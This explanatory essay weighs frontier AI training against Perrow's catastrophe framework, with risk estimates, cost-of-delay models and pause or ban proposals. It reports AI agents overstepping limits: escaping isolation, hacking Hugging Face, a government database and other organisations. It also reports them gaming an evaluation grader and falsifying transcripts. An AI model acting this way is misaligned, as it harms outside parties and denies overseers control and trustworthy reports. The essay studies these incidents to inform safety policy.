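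These judgements concerned possible accidents rather than past ones. Recombinant DNA was in the top group although it had not caused a disaster. Past accidents at chemical plants supported an estimate of hundreds of deaths, but within a year Bhopal had killed thousands. Past accidents can therefore set a lower limit on catastrophic potential, but not an upper one.

In frontier training, the operators are the engineers who run it, and second-party victims would be other employees and the company's customers. A model that escaped control would mostly harm people with no connection to the developer, and permanent damage would also harm future generations. Perrow gave the most weight to these last two groups.

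Perrow counted deaths, so a theft of data does not count as a catastrophe on his measure, however many people it affects. AI researchers often set a much higher threshold. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines a risk as catastrophic when it affects about 10 percent of the world's population (roughly 800 million people) and as existential when humanity could never recover. An AI accident that killed 500 bystanders would be a catastrophe for Perrow but would fall well below the 10 percent threshold.

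### Two routes to harm

A model may act on the outside world while its developer is still training it, testing it or using it internally. Training may also give a model a goal or a flaw that does no damage until after the model's release.

Only the first of these is strictly a training accident. Harm after release still belongs in the rating if the flaw came from training, because Perrow rated recombinant DNA by what an organism might do after leaving the laboratory. The main difference is that a model is normally released deliberately, so the developer has another chance to find the flaw. That chance helps less when the flaw is hard to detect, as emergent misalignment can be.

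Either route could be more dangerous. A released model reaches far more people, and if the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall it. But a model in testing may be more capable than anything on the market, and may run without the safeguards the developer adds for customers.

Perrow's accidents are events that the people who design and run a system did not intend. If a model breaks into a computer network and no developer wanted it to, the break-in is an accident in this sense, even though the model acted purposefully. An attack that a person orders a released model to carry out is not. Grey and Segerie similarly distinguish misuse, where people use AI to do harm, from misalignment, where the model pursues goals its developers did not intend. They treat accidents as something that makes both more likely, whereas in Perrow's terms the harm from misalignment is itself an accident.

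Whether a model is pursuing a goal affects how much harm an accident could do. At Bhopal, the wind, the nearby population and the lack of warning coincided by chance. A model pursuing a goal can search for weaknesses and combine them, so a catastrophe might not require several independent conditions to coincide by chance.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The main case so far occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Many copies of each model ran as agents, working through tasks on their own using tools. Some agents escaped the isolated computers OpenAI had put them on and broke into Hugging Face.

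Two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

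Many of these agents had been given tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for another way to get a passing score. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked, not to steal answers. This gained them nothing, because OpenAI's grader did not include the check they were trying to get past, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

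The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took full control of one. They obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform and a limited amount of private data. Later they gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products, but quarantined the model mainly responsible and delayed some of its frontier training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had also entered other companies' systems.

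Nobody died, so this was not a catastrophe by Perrow's standard. It looks like a system accident, though, because several ordinary failures combined in a way OpenAI had not foreseen. Some of the test tasks had no solution. The agents could communicate through a software service they shared. OpenAI monitored the reasoning of models in many of its training runs, but not in this evaluation.

Warnings also failed to reach the right people, as they had before Three Mile Island. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp the significance of what the team had noticed. The attack on Hugging Face began around 11 July, and OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than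 a day before the break-in.

The attack took place during a test, but the behaviour behind it began in training. OpenAI traced the first unauthorised message and the first unauthorised internet access to May, when it was training new research models. During one run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, agents increasingly probed the systems around them and communicated without permission, and the training process reinforced some of this probing. The training run was therefore partly the cause, and the incident counts as a training accident if training is taken to include the whole pipeline.

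OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to compromise systems in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This is reassuring about released products but less so about training and testing, where OpenAI had left those protections out.

The figures are approximate. Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. About 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated contained passages that the agents under investigation had falsified, though only on a small scale. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators suggested in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it might be the last such warning.

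### Other accidents during testing

An AI agent can break into a computer system even when its task doesn't involve hacking. In June 2026, OpenAI was testing whether its models could answer questions about Australia, including some on healthcare spending. Whiteman, Gold and Saltman report in *'Extreme concern' over first known AI hack of a government system* that an agent bypassed the blocks on Australia's Medicare statistics database. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it read non-public files and wrote files of its own.

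OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Australia's defence minister called the impact "relatively minor". But OpenAI did not discover the break-in until August. It told the government on 10 September by writing to a public mailbox, and the responsible minister learned of it five days later than necessary.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an accident in 2026. It disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test, which involved seven models and 122 runs, had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had pursued a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on.

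### What a more capable model could do

The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and some GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part. OpenAI's newer models are considerably better at breaking into networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed.

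Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. GPT-6.2 Astra got through it in all 12 attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The conditions favoured the models. The network was small, no people or AI systems were responding to the attack, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had planned. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

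Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found that neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol could solve any challenge in the top category of a test on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the challenges rated "Hard", compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result is a poor guide to what customers can do with the public versions. It is more relevant to a training accident, because OpenAI had also reduced the safeguards in its July tests. AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it has shown. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold. A model can reach that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

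If a model with these abilities escaped during a test, it could disrupt a hospital network or a power grid, and hundreds of people might die. This is an inference, because no AI accident has yet done anything like this. The agents in July were pursuing test scores and had no reason to cause damage, but on 4 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, their activity overloaded an internal OpenAI service and put it out of action. That outage was a nuisance, but a similar one in an intensive care unit could be fatal.

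### Estimates of the worst case

If an accident in frontier training could kill hundreds of people, its catastrophic potential would be similar to that of a chemical plant. The argument for ranking it higher depends on the possibility of human extinction or a permanent loss of control, and there is no record of either. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a December 2025 essay by a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer, compares this risk with those that other industries accept. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligent AI under present conditions, published the essay, which gives only its author's views.

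Engineers use a risk matrix, a grid with the probability of an event on one axis and the severity of its consequences on the other. Assessors usually estimate probabilities for a single year and round them to the nearest power of ten. They look for the worst credible event. At a refinery, a reactor explosion is credible but a meteor strike is not.

| Risk | Probability | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
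| Highest single risk that a well-run US oil company routinely accepts | About 1 in 10,000 a year | One death |
| NASA's limit for a crewed mission | 1 in 270 per mission | Death of the crew |
| Arthur Compton's limit for the first atomic bomb | 3 in 1,000,000 | Death of everyone |
| Median estimate for AI in a 2023 expert survey | 5 to 10 percent in total | Human extinction |

The first figure is close to an average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash. Some scientists on the Manhattan Project feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Compton, a physicist on the project, decided to leave if the calculated chance was above three in a million. An estimate of 5 percent is more than 16,000 times his limit.

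The engineer concludes that a mature industry facing such a risk would halt work immediately, and considers extinction far more likely than the survey respondents did. The engineer also estimates, very roughly, that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that heavy investment in alignment research would cut it by another factor of 10. Even if both measures achieved the largest of these reductions, a 5 percent risk would fall only to 50 in a million, still about 17 times Compton's limit.

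The essay acknowledges several problems with the comparison. The survey figure covers the whole field of AI, while the industrial figures each cover one hazard or one mission. The matrix also ignores the benefits of AI, which could be very large. In addition, people could cause extinction by misusing AI, which would not be a training accident. The survey's median varied between 5 and 10 percent with the wording of the question, and the respondents answered three years before the accidents of 2026.

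### The risk of a single training run

Developers and regulators decide about individual training runs, so a total risk for the whole field is of limited use to them. Suppose the next 50 frontier runs carry a total risk of catastrophe of 5 percent, and each run has the same probability *p* of causing one, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 pass safely is (1 − *p*)^50. This must equal 0.95, so *p* = 1 − 0.95^(1/50), which is about 0.001025, or 1 in 975.

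The answer depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Total risk | Number of runs that share it | Risk per run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 50 | 1 in 975 |
| 10 percent | 50 | 1 in 475 |
| 1 percent | 50 | 1 in 4,975 |
| 5 percent | 5 | 1 in 98 |

The 1 percent row would apply if training accidents made up a fifth of the 5 percent. The last row would apply if the first 45 models were too weak to cause a catastrophe and all the risk came from the final five. This seems more realistic than spreading the risk evenly across the models, because a model has to be very capable before anyone could lose control of it permanently.

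A risk of 1 in 975 is lower than NASA's limit, but astronauts volunteer, and a failed mission kills only the crew. It is also about 340 times Compton's limit. Dividing the total risk among fifty runs can make each run look tolerable to the company about to start it, although the total doesn't change.

The runs may not be independent either. Current training methods may work well up to some level of ability and fail beyond it. In that case, a long series of safe runs would be weak evidence about the first run to cross that level.

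### The case for a lower rating

Perrow would have distrusted these numbers even more than those for nuclear accidents, because nobody has any experience of extinction. MIRI's engineer concedes that the estimates depend largely on arguments about how intelligent minds would behave, which some people find much more convincing than others do. The median of such opinions, even divided by 50, is not a measurement. But the same objection applies to anyone who puts the risk near zero. The experts Perrow criticised had been too confident that core melts would not happen.

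Sceptics who expect AI accidents to do limited, recoverable harm can cite the accidents so far. The damage at Hugging Face and in Australia was modest, and no patient or customer is known to have suffered from either. The July agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the test. A larger accident might also begin with small, visible steps, which would give people time to react. Perrow found some similar reassurance in the record of chemical plants.

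This is a reasonable argument about the models of mid-2026, but it is weaker for their successors. Recovery depended on someone noticing the problem, which took OpenAI about a week after the attack on Hugging Face began and about two months in the Australian case. It also depended on the developer controlling the hardware, because ending a test would not stop a model that had copied its weights to computers elsewhere. The accidents so far involved models that could not have broken into Zero Energy, or at least had not shown that they could.

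Even a sceptic has reason to place frontier training near chemical plants on Perrow's horizontal axis, because doing so requires only that an escaped model could disrupt one essential service. Placing it beside nuclear weapons requires taking seriously the possibility of permanent loss of control. The placement beside nuclear weapons seems closer to how Perrow treated recombinant DNA.

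## What would it cost to do without the next frontier model?

Society would lose far less by doing without the next frontier model than by doing without AI, because people would keep the models they already have. If no developer trained the next model, society would mainly lose time, though some patients might die waiting for a treatment that a stronger model could have helped to find. If only one country chose not to train it, that country could also lose military and economic power to a rival, which might be a much larger loss.

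### What society would give up

Perrow's vertical axis measures the cost of alternatives, so it depends on what would replace the technology. When he weighed nuclear power, he compared reactors with other ways of making electricity. The value of electricity itself did not count in favour of reactors, since people would still have it. Applied to frontier training, the axis should measure how much better off society would be with the next, stronger model than with present ones, which excludes the benefits AI already provides.

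Considering only the next model can also make the loss from doing without it look too small. Each of fifty models can look dispensable on its own, just as the risk of each of fifty training runs can look tolerable. A society that turned down every new model for thirty years would give up a great deal, even if it hardly missed any one of them. A fair comparison weighs risk against gain at the same scale, whether for one model or for the whole series.

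Gains and risks also tend to rise together. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Stanford economist Jones (2023) observes that AI seems most likely to threaten humanity in the same circumstances in which it would raise living standards most. For example, GPT-6 Astra succeeded against the simulated company network where GPT-5.6 Sol failed. A company could use Astra to find weak points in its own network before attackers do, but the same ability would make an escaped model more dangerous.

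### How Perrow's judgement of nuclear power held up

Perrow thought society could give up nuclear power at a serious but bearable cost, and Germany has since tested this. After the Fukushima disaster, it closed ten of its seventeen reactors between 2011 and 2017, and the last in April 2023. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimates the cost of the closures up to 2017. It uses a machine learning model, trained on hourly data from German power plants, to predict what each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. The closures cut nuclear output by about 53 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, or 38 percent. Hard coal plants produced 28.5 TWh more than they otherwise would have, gas plants 8.3 TWh more, and net imports rose by 10.2 TWh.

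The net cost came to about $12 billion a year, roughly a third of a percent of Germany's national income. Higher operating costs made up $1.6 billion of this and climate damage $1.8 billion. The largest part, $8.7 billion, was the value the economists placed on about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. Over ten years, that would be more deaths than the highest figure Perrow gave for Bhopal. The economists valued the reduction in accident risk and nuclear waste at only $0.2 billion a year.

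They also asked how likely an accident would have to be for the closures to pay for themselves. If the reactors would otherwise have run about ten years longer, the closures cost a total of about $250 billion over 21 years. A disaster on the scale of Fukushima might cost $750 billion. The closures would therefore break even only if the chance of such a disaster in Germany over those 21 years were one in three, which is far above even pessimistic estimates.

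The cost estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. Jarvis and colleagues valued each life at $7.9 million, and a value of $3 million would reduce the total to $6.4 billion a year. When they used readings from pollution monitors near the plants, the estimated cost of the deaths fell from $8.7 billion to $4.3 billion. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022), the published version of the study, gives a lower range of €3 to €8 billion a year. WePlanet, which campaigns for nuclear power, puts the premature deaths at 19,200, but it assumes that coal replaced 98 percent of the lost output, whereas Jarvis and colleagues found that gas and imports also played a large role.

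Defenders of the phase-out reply that renewable energy more than filled the gap. Graichen and Hein (2021), in *10 years after Fukushima*, point out that Germany's nuclear output fell by 76 TWh between 2010 and 2020 while renewable output rose by 150 TWh. Coal generation also fell, and power cuts became shorter. They concede that coal generation would have fallen sooner if the reactors had stayed open and renewables had grown just as fast, but they doubt that renewables would have grown so fast without the phase-out. Oeko-Institut's *The nuclear phase-out* calculates that running two of the last reactors for longer would have lowered wholesale prices by only 0.5 to 0.8 percent.

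The argument about renewables holds only if the phase-out caused much of their growth. To make up for the lost nuclear output, it would have had to cause about half of the growth by 2020, or 76 of the 150 TWh. When Jarvis and colleagues assumed a smaller effect, an extra 30 TWh of renewables a year, the cost fell only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. They still found that coal and imports had filled most of the gap.

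Germany's nuclear phase-out has stayed popular despite its cost. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) reports that 81 percent of residents supported it in a 2015 survey. This may be partly because people can trace a nuclear accident to a reactor, but can't trace a death from air pollution to a particular coal plant. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has called the phase-out a "strategic mistake", according to IntelliNews' *Wind and solar overtake fossil fuels in Germany for the first time*, but his government has ruled out a return to conventional nuclear power.

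Perrow was right that a rich country could manage without reactors, but he gave too little weight to the harm from what replaced them. He had "safe coal-fired plants" in mind, but the coal plants Germany used instead killed people in normal operation. We could misjudge frontier training in the same way if we assumed that its replacement would be harmless.

### Three alternatives to the next model

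The simplest alternative is to keep using present models. People could still find new uses for them, because much of a model's usefulness depends on how people use it after training. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had worked for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Running more copies for longer might yield further results without another training run, but it could not replace every gain from a stronger model, such as Astra's ability to break into the simulated network. Present models would also keep their faults, including the tendency to cheat on tests.

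Another alternative is to train narrow models for particular tasks, such as hurricane forecasting. The news agency AFP reported in November 2026 that three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's hurricane model are, on average, as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. The model learned from records of past weather and storms, so it didn't depend on training a frontier language model. GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind weather model, took about four weeks to train on 32 chips, whereas Meta used up to about 16,000 chips to train its largest Llama 3 model.

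Drug discovery is a similar case. By 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Insilico Medicine had used AI tools built for biology and chemistry to select rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs. The company gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial in September 2026, and the trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. A stronger model might find more candidate drugs, but people would still have to test them on patients.

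Narrow models work best where researchers have plenty of data and a clear measure of success. They can't easily replace a general model that writes software, reads research across several fields and plans its own experiments. If the next frontier model's main benefit were faster research of every kind, relying on narrow models instead would sacrifice much of that benefit. Narrow models aren't automatically safe either, since one that designs useful proteins might also help someone design a toxin.

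Developers could also train the next model more slowly. People would still get most of its benefits, but later, and those who died in the meantime would get none. The delay is worthwhile only if developers use the time to reduce the risk. Economists and philosophers have tried to work out how much delay is justified.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones's simplest model supposes that AI raises consumption per person by 10 percent for each year society runs it, compared with about 2 percent a year in recent American history. The gains last forever, and everyone shares them equally. But each year of running the AI also brings a fixed chance of human extinction. Society should continue as long as

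*g* > *δ* × *v*

where *g* is the extra growth, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, and *v* is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. A typical American estimate values a year of life at $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is about 6.

Suppose the chance of extinction is 1 percent a year and *v*, the value of life relative to consumption, is 6. Another year then brings an expected loss of 6 percent and a gain of 10 percent, so society should continue. As people grow richer, however, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so *v* rises. They should stop when it reaches 10, because the loss then equals the gain.

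How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

| Yearly chance of extinction | γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
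|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33 percent |
| 1 percent | 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4 percent |
| 2 percent | 1 or 2 | 0 | Today's | 0 |

In the middle row, γ is 2 and the value of a year of life is *v* = 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption relative to today. So *v* is 6 today and reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, or about 1.57, which takes about 4.5 years at 10 percent growth. In the bottom row, the loss from another year is 12 percent and the gain is 10 percent, so society should stop at once.

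Jones calls the two extinction rates "completely made up" and uses them to show how much the answer depends on the rate. The answer also depends on whether AI improves health. In a second version of the model, AI carries a one-time extinction risk at the start, and society should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent when γ is 2. If AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limit rises to 29 percent, because additional years of life lose value more slowly than additional dollars.

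Jones's rule can also apply to a single model, counting only the gain over present models. Spreading a 5 percent risk of catastrophe over fifty training runs gives each run a 1 in 975 chance. If all the harm were extinction, a run would have to raise everyone's consumption permanently by 6/975, or about 0.6 percent, to justify that risk. That is less than four months of ordinary American growth, and a much stronger model might well achieve it. With a 1 in 98 chance, the model would have to add about 6 percent, or three years of growth.

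This makes the next model look worth having if the choice is now or never, but developers can usually wait. Jones's second version discounts the future by about 2 percent a year, a rate that includes the chance of dying. At that rate, delaying a permanent gain by a year loses about 2 percent of its value. A run that only just passes Jones's test is therefore worth delaying if a year of safety work would cut its risk by more than 2 percent, for example from 1 in 975 to 1 in 1,000. For a model with ten times the gain and the same risk, the year would have to cut the risk by 20 percent.

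Jones leaves safety research and delay out of the main calculation but acknowledges that waiting may be best while the risk can still fall. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extends the model to include pauses. A correction in August 2025 fixed an error in the code, and the corrected results showed that some pauses were worthwhile after all.

### How long is it worth waiting?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest case that delay is harmful. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares creating superintelligent AI to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure most diseases and stop ageing. He considers only the interests of people alive now.

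Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without it and about 1,400 years with it, because their death rate would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or when *x* is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, *x* would have to be below about 33 percent.

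Comparing launching now with launching later gives more cautious answers. The table shows some optimal waiting times in Bostrom's basic model, which depend on how fast safety research reduces the risk.

| Chance that an immediate launch kills everyone | Risk falls by 10 percent a year | Risk falls by 50 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | No wait | 7 months |
| 20 percent | 8 months | 2.6 years |
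| 50 percent | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80 percent | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

The waits would be longer if people valued the distant future less. At a 3 percent discount rate, the 8 months in the table become 2.6 years, and never launching would be justified if the risk were 50 percent and research could not reduce it.

The basic model also overstates how many people die while they wait. It assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent a year, to match the remaining life expectancy of 40 years. The actual rate is about 0.76 percent of the world's population a year (170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year), because most people now alive will die decades from now. In Bostrom's model, waiting is worthwhile until the yearly fall in risk roughly equals the yearly death rate multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10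 percent a year, a death rate of 2.5 percent makes it best to launch after 8 months, when the risk reaches 18.6 percent. With a death rate of 0.76 percent, it is best to wait about 11 years, until the risk reaches about 6 percent. Allowing for people growing older would shorten the wait somewhat, and a starting risk of 5 percent would still justify no wait.

The calculation also treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97 percent of people. Few would accept the certain deaths so that the survivors could live for 1,400 years. The calculation leaves out future generations too, which matters even more here because Perrow gave them special weight and extinction would prevent them from existing. Bostrom says a complete judgement would have to include these considerations. The mathematician Olle Häggström still objects to the paper in *full speed ahead*,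 describing it as mostly in favour of rushing and calling such a position abhorrent in present circumstances.

Bostrom's results concern superintelligence, and the next frontier model may fall well short of that. If it can't cure ageing, delaying it would cause far fewer deaths than delaying superintelligence, unless the delay also holds up every later model. Bostrom suggests moving quickly until developers could build superintelligence, then pausing briefly before they fully deploy it. Such a pause would come too late to prevent an accident during training or testing, like the break-in at Hugging Face.

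Waiting can also increase the risk if developers keep running dangerous models in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) weighs this against the value of safety research. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's present models carry a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each month, and its future models carry a total of 5 percent. If research reduces both risks by 5 percent a month, a month's pause removes about 0.25 percentage points of future risk and adds about 0.1 from the present models. If research reduces them by only 1 percent a month, the pause removes 0.05 points and adds 0.1, so the total risk rises. A developer could also reduce the risk of waiting by keeping its present models away from outside computers.

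### If one side stops and another continues

All these calculations treat society as a single decision-maker, but several companies and countries are training frontier models. According to the race argument, a developer or country that stops loses income and influence, while a rival takes the lead and trains the model anyway, perhaps with less care. If so, whoever stops gives up a lot and may still not prevent the catastrophe.

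Perrow addressed a similar argument from biotechnology investors who feared losing the market to Japan. He replied that the public could buy the Japanese products. He also claimed, according to the *Columbia* reviewer, that a lower risk of catastrophe would more than make up for companies' losses and any wider economic damage. The investors were objecting to stricter rules, so Perrow did not have to defend giving up the technology altogether.

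His reply works well for ordinary products. A patient benefits from a new drug no matter which country's model helped find it, and a coastal town can use a foreign hurricane forecast. Investors in the country that stopped would mostly bear the losses.

The reply is weaker when a model brings economic power. A foreign supplier could raise its prices, cut off access, or keep its strongest models for itself and sell only older ones. If the models it kept sped up research on their successors, as METR found at Anthropic, the supplier's lead might grow. Customers would then get some of the benefits but depend on a company or government they could not control.

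The reply fails for military power, because a country can buy medicine from a rival but can't count on buying protection from that rival's attacks. A model that can break into well-defended networks could give its owner an advantage in espionage or war, and the owner would have good reason not to share it. Perrow did not think military competition settled the question. He would have abandoned nuclear weapons too, though few governments that have them have agreed with him.

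Another weakness of Perrow's reply, even for genetic engineering, is that importing the benefits would not keep out the risk. A country that closes a chemical plant and imports the product reduces the danger to its own people. But an engineered organism that escaped in Japan could eventually have reached the United States, and an escaped AI model could cross borders within seconds. As with coal in Germany, the result depends on what replaces the missing technology, and a careless rival's model would be a much worse replacement than present models.

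How much would be lost also depends on whose losses are counted. A military lead for one country is a disadvantage for its rivals, so for humanity as a whole a change of leader is partly a transfer, with no loss if the new leader is equally careful and benign. Perrow's chart concerns what society would give up, and on that reading the lead itself should count for little. But a national government will give it great weight, and may refuse to stop unless a treaty also binds its rivals.

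The race argument is weaker against a short delay, because a leader does not lose its position as soon as it stops. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind, and finds that the leader can pause alone for about 12 months before being overtaken. That figure is not independent evidence, because the model's settings were chosen to produce a 12-month catch-up time. A real follower might be faster if it could steal the leader's weights, or slower if it relied on copying the leader's published work. A leader can delay alone for a while, but the harm to its position grows sharply once the delay lasts longer than its lead.

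## What would abandoning frontier training mean, and is a pause the same thing?

Abandoning frontier training would mean that developers stop permanently, whereas a pause is meant to end. Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power because he thought the danger lay in the basic process, and that better operators and more experience could do little about it. People who want a pause in AI training believe that research or new institutions could make the next model safer to train. Their reasoning is closer to Perrow's case for restricting technologies whose risks could be lowered with considerable effort.

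Germany's nuclear phase-out was an abandonment, since it set dates for closing reactors and none for reopening them. Research on recombinant DNA, by contrast, was paused. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments. In 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with rules that required stricter containment for experiments judged more dangerous, and the work resumed. In 1984 Perrow listed recombinant DNA among the technologies to restrict.

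A pause can be hard to tell from abandonment when it depends on a condition that nobody knows how to meet, because it may last just as long. The two still differ in the reason for stopping. Supporters of a halt are asking for a pause if they can name something that would change their rating of the technology and they expect people to work towards it.

### What the main proposals would forbid

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A month later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) set out a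 draft treaty written for MIRI, which also published the reliability engineer's case for a ban. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that contains both a ban and a pause, which they summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | To whom | Until when | How anyone would find a breach | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
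| Open letter, 2023 | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories | At least six months | No method given | Pause |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Everyone | Scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and the public strongly supports it | No method given | Pause |
| MIRI draft agreement, 2025 | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Member countries, with pressure on the rest | Safety conditions hold, potentially after decades | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews, whistleblowers | Long pause |
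| Sanders–Casar bill, first part | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Any person or entity | No end | Federal monitoring of frontier systems | Abandonment |
| Sanders–Casar bill, second part | Advanced AI development | Developers under US law | A new regulator is running and has set rules | Federal monitoring of frontier systems | Pause |

The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted laboratories to spend the six months writing shared safety rules with outside experts. If the laboratories would not agree to stop, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. No leading developer stopped, and companies have since trained many models stronger than GPT-4. A fixed period also has the weakness that it ends whether or not anyone has learned anything. The 2025 statement corrected this by replacing the fixed period with two conditions, but it left open who would decide whether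 scientists agreed.

### A treaty based on chips

The MIRI draft is much more specific and sets limits on the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low by present standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using existing models, and the draft makes exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

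The United States and China would lead the coalition, whose members would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would begin with export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join or broke the rules, and its members could then disrupt a project by other means.

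A small hidden group that stayed within the limit of 16 chips could easily break the lower training limit of 10^22 operations, but would take years to break the upper limit of 10^24. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them working at half that speed would need roughly two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one.

This margin shrinks as algorithms improve, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After four years at that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 operations to train would take about 1.2 × 10^22, and the same 16 chips could train it in 18 days. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer design that underlies current language models is thought to have saved about two years' worth of computation by itself.

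The draft would in effect abandon the present way of building superintelligence and pause the attempt to build it at all. Scher and colleagues start from the claim in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. Like Perrow's case for abandoning nuclear reactors, this is a claim about the structure of the technology. But they would lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years, experts agreed that the methods worked, and strong controls on misuse were in place.

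*Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, also relies on limits to computation. Aguirre proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with chips reporting their use directly to it. The agency could lower the legal limit to offset better algorithms. This would let governments keep the limit in force for a long time without banning as much research, if they noticed each improvement soon enough.

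### The Sanders–Casar bill

The permanent part of the Sanders–Casar bill applies to superintelligence. A system counts as superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

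The bill also covers some systems that fall short of superintelligence. The magazine Reason reported in November 2026 that it outlaws systems with certain "precursor" traits. According to Common Dreams, it would prohibit programs that can subvert shutdown commands. In Sanders and Casar's summary, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including the ability to subvert shutdown commands and to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. The agency would also monitor frontier systems at every stage and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

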